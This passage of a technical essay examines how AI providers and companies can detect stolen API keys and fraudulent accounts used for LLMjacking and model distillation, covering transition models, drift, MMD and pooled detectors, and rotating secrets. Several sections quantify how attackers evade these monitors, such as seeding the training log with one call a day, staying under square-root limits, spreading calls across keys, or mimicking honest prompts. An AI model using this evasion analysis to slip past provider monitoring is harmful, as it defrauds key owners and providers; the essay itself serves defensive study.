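Former staff can be even harder to detect. Suppose an engineer leaves the company on 31 May but keeps using its key for private work, from the same laptop and at the same hours. The usage log may look the same on 1 June, so the company needs its staff records to recognise the misuse. If the whole team shared the key, colleagues will also keep using it after the engineer leaves, and the company can't shut out one person without replacing the key for everybody.

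### Marking identities as closed

Lehtonen's remedy is to mark products in the database once they leave the supply chain, for example when a pharmacy dispenses them. Any later scan of the same number raises an alarm, because the identity has reached an end state in the access model. The operator can detect the clone without observing a second user, but has to know when the genuine product left.

The owner of an API key can also revoke it, which stops a thief from using it. If the service logs rejected calls, any later attempt to use the key shows that it is still stored somewhere, although the call may come from a forgotten script.

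Deciding when to retire a key is harder. Closing keys automatically after 90 days without a call would break a report that runs once a year. It also wouldn't stop a thief who finds the key within those 90 days, because the thief's calls would restart the count.

The closing date therefore has to come from outside the usage log, for example from a project plan or a notice that an employee is leaving. For replicas, it can come from the autoscaler. If the autoscaler stops the Singapore replica at 14:30 and the register closes R2 at the same time, a call made with R2 at 14:40 means either a copy is running or the register is wrong.

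## Is legitimate use regular enough to learn?

Even if a credential has one continuing user, the detector can only recognise a stranger if that user has stable habits. Regularity requires that past use predicts future use and that the training log, from which the analyst estimates the model of legitimate use, contains no misuse. Researchers have measured a lot of traffic to AI services, but mostly to run servers more efficiently. Their data provide some evidence about whether past use predicts future use, but almost none about whether training logs contain misuse.

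### Bursts and daily cycles

The coefficient of variation (CV) is a common measure of how unevenly calls arrive. It is the standard deviation of the gaps between calls divided by their mean. A job that runs exactly every fifteen minutes has a CV of 0. Calls that arrive independently at a constant average rate have a CV of 1, and a CV above 1 means that calls come in bursts separated by long pauses.

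*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.54 billion requests to models on Alibaba's cloud platform. The CV was often above 1 and changed from day to day. Requests to the largest general-purpose model came in bursts on Monday and Tuesday but arrived steadily by Thursday. Volume peaked in the afternoon and dropped in the early morning. Average prompt length also varied with the time of day, by a factor of up to 1.63.

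Bursty calls can still be predictable. A program that always sends ten calls one second apart and then waits an hour has a CV of about 3. But a first-order model uses only the latest call, which isn't enough to determine whether the burst is over. If it also uses a single range of waiting times, as Lehtonen's did, that range runs from one second to an hour, so a thief's call half an hour into the pause looks normal.

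Chat use appears to be more regular than API use. *BurstGPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers 213 days of traffic to OpenAI's models on Azure from a regional provider with more than 3,000 users. Chat use peaked on weekdays and during working hours. API calls came in dense, irregular clusters with no daily or weekly rhythm, and the researchers suspect that software sent them automatically. The time of day may therefore be more useful for detecting stolen chat accounts than stolen API keys.

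However, these are totals, which can hide the habits of individual users. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FineServe*, found no pronounced daily cycle in the volume of 1.48 billion requests to a global marketplace for AI models, which they attributed to its worldwide customers. Total volume could stay roughly flat even if customers in Asia, Europe and America all kept strict office hours.

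### How steady are individual customers?

Xiang and colleagues also separated their traffic by client, meaning an end user or an application that calls the service. For one small general-purpose model, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. Over 48 hours, the top clients' request rates varied a lot, but their burstiness and request lengths stayed mostly stable. In a separate set of image requests, one large client sent images of the same size throughout the 24-hour measurement.

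This study is the best evidence here that AI use is regular, and it suggests that a detector should give more weight to what a client sends than to how much it sends. But the study covered only 48 hours, which is too short to show whether a pattern learned in one month still holds in the next. It also didn't measure transitions between networks, programs and models, which the access model needs.

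Smaller clients' usage patterns are harder to learn. The model received 767 million requests in a month. If the 48-hour shares held all month, the other 2,383 clients averaged about 1,100 requests a day, and many of them probably sent far fewer.

Fixed jobs should be the easiest to learn. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) studies groups of repeated automated tasks on a large agent platform, including the intervals at which they recur. If a service account runs only one such job, like the fifteen-minute support-ticket job, a thief can use its key unnoticed at few times and from few places. Theft becomes harder to detect once somebody also uses the key for experiments.

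### Conversations and agents

In a conversation, the timing of the next call depends on how long the person spends reading and thinking. Xiang and colleagues found that the time between turns with one reasoning model (a model that works through a problem before it answers) was typically around 100 seconds, but the distribution had an extremely long tail. Requests to the reasoning models were also less bursty, with a coefficient of variation mostly close to 1 or below.

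An agent's calls mix automated and human timing. According to *TraceLab* (2026), the user's message starts a coding agent's first model call, and the result of a tool, such as a test run, starts each later one. The wait between two calls is therefore either the running time of a tool or the time until a person comes back. In 24-hour traces of three applications, including 35,037 sessions of a coding agent, *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that sessions spent far more time idle than working. A three-hour wait is little reason for suspicion if the agent often resumes after three hours.

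An analyst could fit separate waiting times for people and tools if the log recorded what triggered each call. *SMetric* (2026) collected this information for a commercial coding agent but had to work out afterwards which calls belonged together, because the requests carried no session identifier.

A detector needs the same grouping when several agents share a key. If five equally busy agents work independently, the previous log entry comes from a different agent about 80% of the time, so the transition probability mostly reflects how the agents' calls happen to interleave.

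### When the pattern changes overnight

Suppose the support-ticket company switches its job to a newly released model on Monday morning. If the model's name is part of the state, the first call has a transition probability of zero. Every later call starts from a state with no history, so the detector may raise 96 false alarms on the first day. Replacing the job with an agent changes the usage pattern more, because one call per ticket may become a dozen, with prompts that grow as the agent adds tool results.

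Statisticians call such changes drift. Zhang, Huang and colleagues motivate their study by suggesting that new model releases may shift demand suddenly. They measured how the distribution of request counts changed from one five-minute window to the next over four months. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (learned numbers) showed the largest shifts. The paper describes these as long-term shifts, but comparing neighbouring windows is a poor way to find slow change, because traffic that doubles over a month barely differs from one window to the next. An operator therefore can't use these results to work out how quickly an access model goes out of date.

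According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told the Financial Times in September 2026 that this was the best time for hackers to slip into companies' accounts, because businesses were only beginning to work out how much AI they would use. A Chinese summary of the interview, IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售 AI 模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版 3%*, adds that a company that has just introduced AI may think a sudden jump in usage is completely normal. Neither report gives figures to support this judgement.

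Hultquist's argument is strongest against alarms based on total volume. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a thief who made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. The support-ticket company makes about 100 calls a day, so it couldn't mistake this for growth. But on the same assumption about monthly shares, the 29 largest clients in the Alibaba data averaged roughly 260,000 requests each in eight hours, so one of them might make 500,000 on a busy day.

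A company that can't predict its volume may still know that all its calls come from one program in two datacentres, so location and client software could stay regular even if volume doesn't. Planned changes are also easier to handle if the company records them. When the support-ticket job switches models, the operator can copy the old model's transition probabilities to the new name, which prevents most of Monday's alarms. This doesn't work for the switch to an agent, because the agent's transitions are new.

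### A test on log-in records

Henshaw and Karmakar (2026), in *From Noise to Signal*, tested how well a learned baseline catches misuse of ordinary computer log-ins rather than calls to AI models. In a laboratory, they used a monitored computer and an attacking one to produce 75 scenarios of normal, borderline and anomalous behaviour. One tool they tested, OpenSearch, learns from past data and flags large deviations, while Wazuh mainly applies fixed rules. They also asked language models to classify a description of each scenario, and Llama 3.1 8B did best.

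The published rates imply these counts:

| Detector | Anomalous scenarios flagged (of 51) | Normal scenarios flagged (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSearch (learned baseline) | 13 | 0 |
| Wazuh (fixed rules) | 16 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 2 |

OpenSearch missed 74.5% of the anomalous scenarios, including 17 of the 20 borderline ones. It raised no false alarms on the 24 normal scenarios, but this is limited evidence of reliability because a detector with a 10% false alarm rate would also raise none about 8% of the time. The comparison with Llama is also uneven, because Llama received a behavioural description with seven cues for each scenario, which probably made its task easier.

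The test shows that a learned baseline can miss a lot even in a small, controlled setting. It doesn't show how well a transition model would perform, since OpenSearch detects unusual values in measurements such as the number of failed log-ins per interval. Henshaw and Karmakar also point out that a detector trained on old data may get worse as users and systems change.

### A thief in the training log

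The training log may already contain calls made with stolen keys when the analyst fits the model. Help Net Security reports that one group collected API keys from public code on GitHub and tested them with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts.

The support-ticket company's three-week log had 2,000 transitions from "Frankfurt, small model", of which two went elsewhere. That gave a probability of 0.001, well below the alarm threshold of 0.01. Now suppose a thief was already making single calls from Singapore, each between two calls from Frankfurt. Each stolen call replaces one transition out of the Frankfurt state with another, so the total stays at 2,000. After $c$ stolen calls, the estimated probability is

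$$\hat P=\frac{2+c}{2000}.$$

| Thief's calls during training | Estimated probability of going elsewhere | Alarm on the next such call? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.001 | yes |
| 10 (about one every two days) | 0.006 | yes |
| 21 (one a day) | 0.0115 | no |
| 63 (three a day) | 0.0325 | no |

One call a day is enough to keep the alarm from going off. The thief can prepare for heavier use in the same way. If each of the 21 visits consists of ten calls in a row, the log gains 189 transitions from "elsewhere" to "elsewhere". The probability that a call from elsewhere is followed by another then rises from zero to about 0.89, so a long series of stolen calls from Singapore raises no alarm.

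More generally, let $\alpha$ be the thief's share of the training transitions from some state, $p$ the legitimate user's true probability of taking a particular step from there, and $r$ the thief's. The analyst's estimate is then, on average,

$$\hat p=(1-\alpha)p+\alpha r.$$

Since $\hat p$ is at least $\alpha r$, the ratio $r/\hat p$ can't exceed $1/\alpha$. If 1% of the training transitions are the thief's, an analyst using this estimate will calculate that a step is at most 100 times as probable under misuse as under legitimate use, however rarely the owner takes it. The same limit applies if the log loses 1% of its entries.

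The simplest precaution is to replace the key just before recording the training log. This locks out anyone who holds only the old key, but it fails if the new key leaks the same way, for example because the company's software still publishes its settings on GitHub. Before training, the operator can also compare the log with the company's own count of calls, since unexplained extra calls are a reason to wait.

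### Pooled and individual models

Training one model on many customers' logs dilutes the entries from any single thief. If 10,000 keys contribute equally and one thief provides 1% of the entries for one key, only one entry in a million comes from the thief. The disadvantage is that the pooled model accepts anything common among customers, even if the key's owner never does it.

Customers also send unequal amounts of traffic. In the Alibaba data, 29 clients sent 90% of it, so a pooled model would mostly describe those clients. Xiang and colleagues found that simulating each client separately produced more realistic traffic than resampling the pool. They were testing a traffic generator, but modeling the differences between clients should also help a detector.

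An operator can combine the two models by starting from the pooled probability and giving the key's own history more weight as it grows:

$$\hat P_{ij}=\frac{n_{ij}+k\,q_{ij}}{n_i+k}.$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of the key's own transitions from state $i$, $n_{ij}$ is how many of them went to state $j$, and $q_{ij}$ is the pooled probability. The operator chooses $k$, the number of observations the pooled probability counts as. Suppose that, across all customers, 8% of transitions from a small model go to a large one, and $k$ is 20. A new key with 20 transitions from the small model, none of them to a large one, gets a probability of $1.6/40=0.04$, so the owner can try the large model without raising an alarm. After 2,000 such transitions, the probability is about 0.0008, and trying the large model raises an alarm.

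The combined model raises fewer false alarms on new keys, but for the same reason it lets thieves do more undetected in a key's first weeks. Later, the model relies mostly on the key's own history, including any calls a thief has made.

### Forgetting and retraining

To keep up with drift, the operator can let old entries count for less. With a forgetting factor $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the detector multiplies every past count by $\rho$ at the end of each day and adds the new day's count:

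$$N_{ij}(d)=\rho\,N_{ij}(d-1)+n_{ij}(d).$$

At $\rho=0.95$, an entry loses 5% of its weight each day, and the model's memory is roughly $1/(1-\rho)=20$ days. The support-ticket log has about 95 transitions a day from "Frankfurt, small model". Suppose the probability of a call from elsewhere starts at 0.001, and somebody then starts calling from Singapore every day, with each call falling between two from Frankfurt. The table shows how many days it takes for the probability to pass the alarm threshold of 0.01 if the detector learns from every entry.

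| Forgetting factor | Approximate memory | Two calls a day | Ten calls a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 days | 60 days | 9 days |
| 0.95 | 20 days | 12 days | 2 days |
| 0.80 | 5 days | 3 days | 1 day |

A detector can't distinguish a thief from a new colleague by usage counts alone. If it learns only from recent usage, it stops raising false alarms about the colleague sooner, but it also starts treating the thief's usage as normal sooner.

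Retraining on a fixed schedule has a similar problem. If the operator refits the model on the first of each month, a thief who starts on the 2nd is checked against the old model for almost a month, while a thief who starts on the 25th may have their activity included in the new model's training data within a week.

The detector could instead learn only from entries that raised no alarm. This keeps the Singapore calls out of the model, but it also keeps out the colleague's, so the colleague will keep setting off alarms. It also doesn't stop a thief who changes the pattern in steps too small to raise an alarm. The operator can ask the owner to confirm a new pattern before adding it to the model, which works for a few changes a month but not for dozens of alarms a day.

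The operator could also train the detector only on entries that are at least 45 days old. By then the owner has normally received a monthly bill that covers them and has had a chance to notice a large theft. Tiny test calls would still get into the training log because they cost too little to stand out on a bill. The detector would also take at least 45 days to learn any legitimate change that the operator doesn't enter by hand.

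## Does misuse look different from legitimate use?

Even a perfect model of the owner's habits will miss a thief who has the same habits. The detection argument leaves out such thieves because it assumes separability, meaning that misuse produces log entries that legitimate use rarely produces. Published incidents support this assumption for thieves who act quickly. There is much less evidence about people who take a little at a time or spread their calls over thousands of accounts.

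### Thefts that any volume plot would show

Security researchers use "LLMjacking" to mean running AI models on stolen access at the victim's expense. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group with Google's incident-response business Mandiant, is the original account of the theft mentioned earlier. The thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, about 17 a second, and left a bill of nearly $1 million, or just under $2 a call.

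At that rate, the thief would reach the support-ticket company's normal daily volume in about six seconds. An alarm set at ten times the daily volume would go off within a minute, after less than $2,000 of stolen calls. To stop this thief, the operator needs an up-to-date count of calls and a way to block the key automatically, but no model of routes or waiting times.

Other victims in the report also had sudden, very large bills. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes Google as saying charges in individual incidents exceeded $100,000 in a single day. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* claims that costs can reach six figures in six minutes, a much stronger claim than the sentence Infosecurity quotes.

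The thief with the 500,000 calls was supplying Jet Night, a service that resells access to AI models. According to Help Net Security, Jet Night's unlimited plan costs about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google believes Jet Night can profit only by using stolen keys. The service has announced several outages, probably because victims noticed the thefts and revoked the keys. Thieves who expect to lose a key within hours have little reason to limit how much they use it.

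These cases can't show what share of thefts are this conspicuous. Mandiant investigates after somebody notices a problem, and a bill for $100,000 is easy to notice. A thief who adds $50 a month to a large customer's bill would probably never appear in such a report.

### Thefts too small to stand out

Some misuse is quiet, like the tiny requests one group used to test keys from GitHub. Counting calls or tokens won't reveal a single short request, but a transition model might if the request comes from an unfamiliar place, as entry 3 did in the support-ticket trace.

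A reseller with many keys can also keep the traffic on each one low. Half a million calls would stand out on one key, but spread over 10,000 keys they come to 50 each. Each owner would see little of the traffic, and only the provider could see all the keys at once.

TechRadar quotes Google's description of an intruder who repeatedly created and deleted service accounts in victims' cloud environments to get around rate limits. Each account leaves only a short usage record, with no earlier history to compare it with. But the creation of the accounts should appear in an administrative log, and few companies create service accounts that often.

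### Accounts without an honest user

Some people open accounts under false pretences instead of stealing credentials. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) claims that three competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, made over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It says they did this for distillation, which means training a less capable model on a stronger model's answers. The post contains no data that would let outsiders check these claims.

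The totals average about 670 exchanges per account, but some accounts must have been much more active. Anthropic attributes over 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot, through "hundreds" of accounts, so those accounts must have averaged more than 3,400 each. By contrast, one proxy network (a business that resells access through accounts it controls) ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with other customers' unrelated requests.

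Anthropic says it identified the companies mainly through network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and had coordinated timing. The prompts were evidence too. Any one of them could have come from an ordinary customer, but variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts.

Hou and colleagues studied a less organised practice, in which programmers turn the free access meant for a chat application into an API. They traced 1,588 paths to AI services in the source code of 513 open-source projects. On 304 of these paths (19.1%), the software selects or rotates between accounts, so an operator with several accounts can use the free allowance of each. On 83.2% of the paths, the software reproduces the requests of the provider's own application, so the client software field in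 the log may do little to distinguish the two. The study shows what the programs can do, but not how many people run them or what their traffic looks like.

Some of this misuse should still be easy to tell apart from legitimate use. One project turned the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle into a back end for coding tools. Few restaurant customers ask for help with software, so these requests should stand out, though they would look normal on a general chat service.

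Unlike a stolen key, a fraudulent or repackaged account has no honest owner, so there is no second user to find and no honest history to learn from. The provider has to compare the account with other customers or look for groups of accounts that behave alike. (The categories can overlap, because a reseller may use both stolen keys and fraudulent accounts.)

### Comparing whole windows of traffic

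Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model API Traffic*, tested a detector that compares customers' prompts to find people who query a model in order to copy it. It judges 1,500 queries together, from one account or many, because each query may look harmless even if the collection doesn't.

An encoder, a small language model, first turns each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the new queries $Y$ and a set $X$ of past legitimate ones:

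$$\text{MMD}^2=\bar k(X,X)+\bar k(Y,Y)-2\,\bar k(X,Y).$$

Here $\bar k$ is the average similarity between two different queries, one from each of the sets in brackets. If both sets come from the same kind of traffic, queries are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. The detector averages this result over 20 reference sets.

Liu and colleagues compared sets of legitimate queries with each other and set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the results, which requires no examples of misuse. This threshold should produce false alarms on about 5% of legitimate windows, but the measured rate was 0.3%. A likely reason is that the alarm uses an average of 20 comparisons, which varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold.

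The test data consisted of fourteen pairings of attackers' queries with normal ones, based on four published methods for copying models. The normal queries came from public collections such as film reviews, news articles and medical questions to a chatbot.

| Attacker's share of the window | Attacker's queries (of 1,500) | Windows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 75 | 59.0% |
| 10% | 150 | 93.7% |
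| 25% or more | at least 375 | 100% |

In the same test, an older detector, PRADA, caught an average of 49.3% of windows with attackers, compared with 90.5% for MMD, and had a false alarm rate of 7.3%. Another detector caught more windows than MMD at the 5% share, 70.5%, but raised false alarms on 14.2% of legitimate windows.

These rates are per window, so they can't be used to identify the query or account responsible. The test was also easier than one on real traffic, because the reference queries and the normal test queries came from the same collection, with no drift between them. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran an MMD test on real chatbot conversations, with thresholds set from past weeks to allow 1% false alarms. The test raised false alarms in 11.6% of weeks and caught only 60% of the simulated copying campaigns that used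 maths questions.

The window size would also be a problem for a small customer. The support-ticket company makes 96 calls a day, so it needs almost 16 days to fill one 1,500-call window. If its traffic resembled the test data, a thief who made 75 of those calls would have about a 41% chance of going undetected.

### How many entries does it take?

The more a thief's calls differ from the owner's, the fewer of them a detector needs. As in the earlier odds calculation, each entry contributes a factor, its probability under misuse divided by its probability under legitimate use. Logarithms turn the product of these factors into a sum. If the owner's entries follow a distribution $P$ and the thief's follow $Q$, each stolen entry adds on average

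$$D=\sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

to the sum. $D$ is called the divergence between misuse and legitimate use, and it is zero if they look the same.

Let $a$ be the false alarm probability that the operator tolerates over the whole period of monitoring. The detector raises an alarm when the product reaches $1/a$. Legitimate entries leave the expected value of the product at 1, so the probability that it ever reaches $1/a$ is at most $a$. Stolen entries increase the logarithm by $D$ each on average, so the alarm comes after about

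$$n\approx\frac{\ln(1/a)}{D}$$

of them.

If an owner sends 5.5% of calls to a large model, a thief sends 14%, and their usage is otherwise identical, $D$ is about 0.05. If the operator tolerates a false alarm probability of one in a million, the detector needs about $13.8/0.05\approx276$ entries. At a tolerance of 1%, it needs about 92, so making false alarms 10,000 times less likely only triples the number of entries needed.

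The detector needs more log entries when the thief imitates legitimate use. If the thief sends 10% of calls to the large model instead of 14%, $D$ falls to about 0.016 and the detector needs about 870 entries.

Khilar applies the same formula, from Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s, to weekly scores instead of single entries. Under this formula, a thief who imitates the owner imperfectly takes longer to detect but remains detectable. The formula assumes that the entries are independent, that the detector knows both distributions, and that all the entries come from the thief. The last assumption may hold for a fraudulent account but seldom does for a stolen key.

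### Misuse diluted in normal traffic

On a stolen key, the owner's calls dilute the thief's. If the thief makes a share $\varepsilon$ of the calls, the entries follow the mixture $(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon Q$. Dividing this by $P$ gives the evidence ratio for an entry $x$:

$$1+\varepsilon u(x),\qquad u(x)=\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}-1.$$

For small $\varepsilon$, the logarithm of this ratio is approximately $\varepsilon u-\varepsilon^2u^2/2$.

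On purely legitimate traffic, $u$ averages zero. Let $V$ be the average of $u^2$ on such traffic. In the mixture, entries with high $u$ are slightly more common, so the term $\varepsilon u$ averages $\varepsilon^2V$. The second term takes away about half of that. The evidence per entry is therefore

$$D_\varepsilon\approx\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2V.$$

A thief who makes half as large a share of the calls leaves only a quarter of the evidence per entry. Over $n$ entries, the evidence stays below the alarm level $\ln(1/a)$ as long as the number of stolen calls, $m=\varepsilon n$, is below

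$$m=\sqrt{\frac{2n\ln(1/a)}{V}}.$$

The volume that can stay hidden thus grows with the square root of total traffic. If an owner sends 20% of calls to a large model and a thief sends 60%, $V$ is exactly 1. The limits below use a tolerance of one in a million.

| Calls in the trace | Stolen calls that can stay hidden | Share of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 530 | 5.3% |
| 1 million | about 5,300 | 0.53% |
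| 100 million | about 53,000 | 0.053% |

With a hundred times as much traffic, a thief can hide only ten times as many stolen calls. This would favor operators of busy keys if they knew the owner's habits exactly. In the second row, however, the thief raises the share of calls to the large model only from 20% to about 20.2%, and most owners' habits probably drift by more than that over a million calls.

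If the operator can't distinguish a one-percentage-point rise from drift, the thief can make 2.5% of all calls without ever being detected by this measure. That is 25,000 calls in a million, and the number of undetected calls grows in proportion to traffic. More data doesn't help, because it doesn't reduce the error in the model of legitimate use.

The square-root rule also fails in the operator's favour when a thief does something the owner never does. $P(x)$ is then zero, $V$ is infinite, and one such log entry is enough to detect the theft. Help Net Security reports that in several of Mandiant's cases, the victim's AI services were off until the intruders switched them on. A company that doesn't use these services has no normal calls for a thief to hide among. Mandiant advises defenders to start by watching for changes to AI accounts and services.

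As earlier sections showed, lost entries and a thief's activity in the training log limit how strongly each log entry can point to misuse. But even if one entry can multiply the odds of misuse by at most 100, three independent entries can multiply them by a million.

Spreading misuse over several keys also dilutes it. If 1,000 of the 10,000 calls on one key are stolen, still with $V=1$, the expected evidence is $10{,}000\times0.1^2/2=50$, well above the 13.8 needed for a tolerance of one in a million. If the thief instead makes 100 calls on each of ten such keys, the expected evidence per key is only 0.5.

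Adding up the evidence from the ten keys gives 5, which meets the 4.6 required for a tolerance of 1% but is not enough for one in a million. Spreading the misuse across ten keys cut the evidence per key to a hundredth, and pooling recovers only a factor of ten. Pooling also requires the operator to know which ten keys to add up. If they are hidden among 10,000 others, the ordinary variation of honest customers hides the evidence when all the keys are included in the sum.

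### The most distinctive honest group

Khilar studied how well a provider can find such a group among its customers from prompts alone, when network addresses and payment details have failed to link the accounts. The monitor searches each week for a group of accounts that behave unusually alike. Honest customers form such groups too. Hundreds of students may ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company may send one template from several accounts.

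A provider can detect a misuse campaign only if it stands out more than that week's most distinctive group of honest users. Khilar calls this threshold the benign-coordination barrier. It depends only on honest traffic, so a provider can measure it without having seen an attack.

The first theorem limits what any detector can do if honest users sometimes behave exactly like a campaign. Let such an honest group appear in a share $\pi$ of weeks. A detector that catches the campaign with probability $h$ must also raise an alarm in a share $h$ of those honest weeks, because it can't tell the two apart. Its overall false alarm rate is then at least $\pi h$. If the provider tolerates at most $\alpha$,

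$$h\le\frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

If a matching honest group appears in one week in five and the provider tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks, no detector can catch more than 5% of such campaigns, even with a better encoder or more computing power.

A second theorem implies that a campaign is harder to detect when there are a larger number of honest groups, because its score has to exceed nearly all of theirs. The theorem assumes that the groups' scores are independent. Khilar's data contradicted this for the main score, whose threshold stayed flat as the number of accounts grew, so the theorem is at best a rough guide.

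A third result concerns the campaign that is hardest to detect. Its prompts follow the same distribution as real users' prompts, except that useful topics are somewhat more common. If useful prompts make up a share $p$ of honest traffic, an attacker who sends $n$ prompts can add only about

$$\sqrt{2p(1-p)\,n\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

useful ones beyond the $pn$ that honest users would have sent anyway. This is the square-root rule again. In Khilar's data, 1.48% of prompts were useful for copying maths skills. Over twelve weeks with 1,640 prompts each, the attacker could add about 51 to the 291 that would have been there anyway.

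That limit applies to an ideal detector that already knows which accounts to watch. If the detector doesn't know this, an attacker can pose as a rare but legitimate type of user. Even then, Khilar calculates that only about 14 posing accounts among 100,000 accounts could stay hidden for twelve weeks. The number is small because only 0.25% of the honest accounts were of that type.

### What pooling across accounts recovers

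Khilar tested detectors on real traffic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, treating each network address as an account. In each simulated campaign, 50 accounts sent a total of about 1,640 prompts a week, or roughly 33 each, and no account sent more than a typical honest one. Detectors that judged one account at a time caught these campaigns in at most 1% of weeks.

The pooled detector represents each account by a vector $y$, which records how the account's topics differ from those in the previous four weeks' traffic. It then looks for accounts whose vectors point in the same direction. The first version gave more weight to accounts with long vectors, so a single honest user who asked only about chemistry could dominate the result.

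An improved version, which Khilar calls hollowed selection, subtracts the week's average from every vector and compares accounts $i$ and $j$ by

$$R_{ij}=\frac{y_i\cdot y_j}{\lVert y_i\rVert\,\lVert y_j\rVert}\quad(i\ne j),\qquad R_{ii}=0.$$

This similarity measures only the direction of each account's vector. Mixing ordinary prompts into an account shortens its vector but barely changes its direction, so the vectors of 50 accounts that all ask about maths half the time still point in almost the same direction. Setting $R_{ii}$ to zero removes each account's similarity to itself. The detector picks the group that stands out most in this table of similarities, scores how strongly its prompts concentrate on a topic, and compares that score with those from past weeks.

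Khilar designed the detectors using one set of weeks, then ran them once, without further changes, on 17 later weeks. The table shows the share of those tests in which each version raised an alarm because of the campaign. The first row shows the false alarm rate, for which the target was 1%.

| Prompts from the 50 accounts | First version | Hollowed selection |
|---|---|---|
| no campaign | 1.8% | 1.9% |
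| maths questions from a training dataset | 86% | 100% |
| half maths questions, half ordinary prompts | 0% | 57% |
| real users' prompts, with more maths | 0% | 4% |
| random real users' prompts | 0% | 0% |

Pooling the accounts therefore recovers much of the lost detection when they all pursue one unusual topic, but almost none when their prompts match those of honest users. The first version's drop from 86% to 0% also shows that a high hit rate against careless attackers is a poor predictor of the hit rate against careful ones.

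The setting favoured the detectors because the 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of all the accounts observed. A large provider may have 100,000 accounts or more, and 50 out of 100,000 is 0.05%. When Khilar reduced the share to 2.5% or below, no detector both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near the target.

In the larger tests, the campaign's accounts still scored above the alarm threshold when Khilar ran the detector on them specifically, but the detector picked other groups when it had to search without that guidance. This suggests that pooling works better once a provider has a lead. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, a search for the accounts most similar to them recovered 96–100% of the whole group. A real search would probably do worse, because the test used thresholds chosen with hindsight and assumed a known campaign size. Still, the result fits Anthropic's description,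 in which network and payment data linked many of the accounts.

An alarm doesn't show that anyone is copying a model. When ten accounts in the simulation sent questions from a standard maths test, as a customer might when evaluating a model, hollowed selection flagged them every time. With three accounts, it flagged them 34% of the time.

The detector also has trouble with campaigns that start slowly. Its threshold is the 99th percentile of past scores, so once more than 1% of the history contains the campaign, the campaign's own scores set the threshold. When Khilar let a campaign grow gradually over eight weeks of training data, hollowed selection's hit rate fell from 98% to 32%.

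### The price of hiding

To measure how much hiding reduced the attacker's gains, Khilar also trained a small model on the answers each campaign would have collected. With 3,000 openly mathematical prompts, the model's score on a maths test rose by 10.4 percentage points. With the least detectable mix, it rose by 2.2 points. The best campaign that escaped every detector raised the score by 4.4 points, 42% of the open campaign's gain.

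This result comes from two training runs of one model with 360 million parameters, and some of the differences are only a handful of test questions. For models that already had the maths skills and only needed to learn the answer format, hiding caused no measurable drop in performance.

A thief who sells access faces no such trade-off over content, because the customers write the prompts. Khilar cites a later Anthropic report on a relay, a service that passes its customers' requests to a model through accounts it controls. The relay forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. If an account's mix of requests matches that of honest users, the first theorem applies and no detector that relies on prompts can tell them apart. Mixing several people's conversations in one account might still expose a relay, but Khilar didn't test this.

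The same report describes a much more conspicuous campaign, with more than 151 million exchanges in three months through more than 3,500 accounts, or several hundred per account per day. All of the exchanges used one fixed prompt, which allowed Anthropic to link them. The volume and the shared prompt exposed this campaign, and the relay had neither to the same degree.

None of these experiments used stolen keys. On a stolen key, the owner's calls would dilute the thief's without any effort by the thief, much as the ordinary prompts do in the third row of the table. But the operator can compare the key's current use with its use before the theft, while a fraudulent account has no earlier legitimate use for comparison. Which effect matters more is an open question.

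A provider that can't distinguish misuse from legitimate use by observing traffic can run an experiment. Khilar proposes slowing down a suspicious group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and checking whether other accounts take over its work. Because the weeks are random, changes in honest traffic that have other causes can't systematically coincide with the slowdowns. In simulations where the provider had flagged about half of a campaign's accounts, the test caught every campaign that moved work to its other accounts. But honest teams that share a queue of tasks shift work the same way, and they set off false alarms in 82–98% of runs. The test also takes twelve weeks and slows down every honest customer in the suspicious group.

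## Rotating secrets as an alternative to learned patterns

If a thief's calls look exactly like the owner's, a learned model cannot tell them apart. The service can make them differ by giving the user a new random value at each use and expecting that value back the next time. Whoever calls first, thief or owner, gets a new value, and the other is left with an old one. Lehtonen and colleagues call this a synchronised secret. It is the simplest kind of rotating secret, a value that the service changes at each use.

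### A new value at every use

On an RFID tag, the secret is a random number of, say, 32 bits, stored in rewritable memory next to the fixed serial number. When a reader scans the tag, the server looks up the serial number, compares the tag's random number with the one on file, and raises an alarm if they differ. It then generates a new number, which the reader writes to the tag. A number that used to be correct suggests that the tag has been copied, while one that the server never issued suggests a forgery, since a forger has only about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of guessing the right number.

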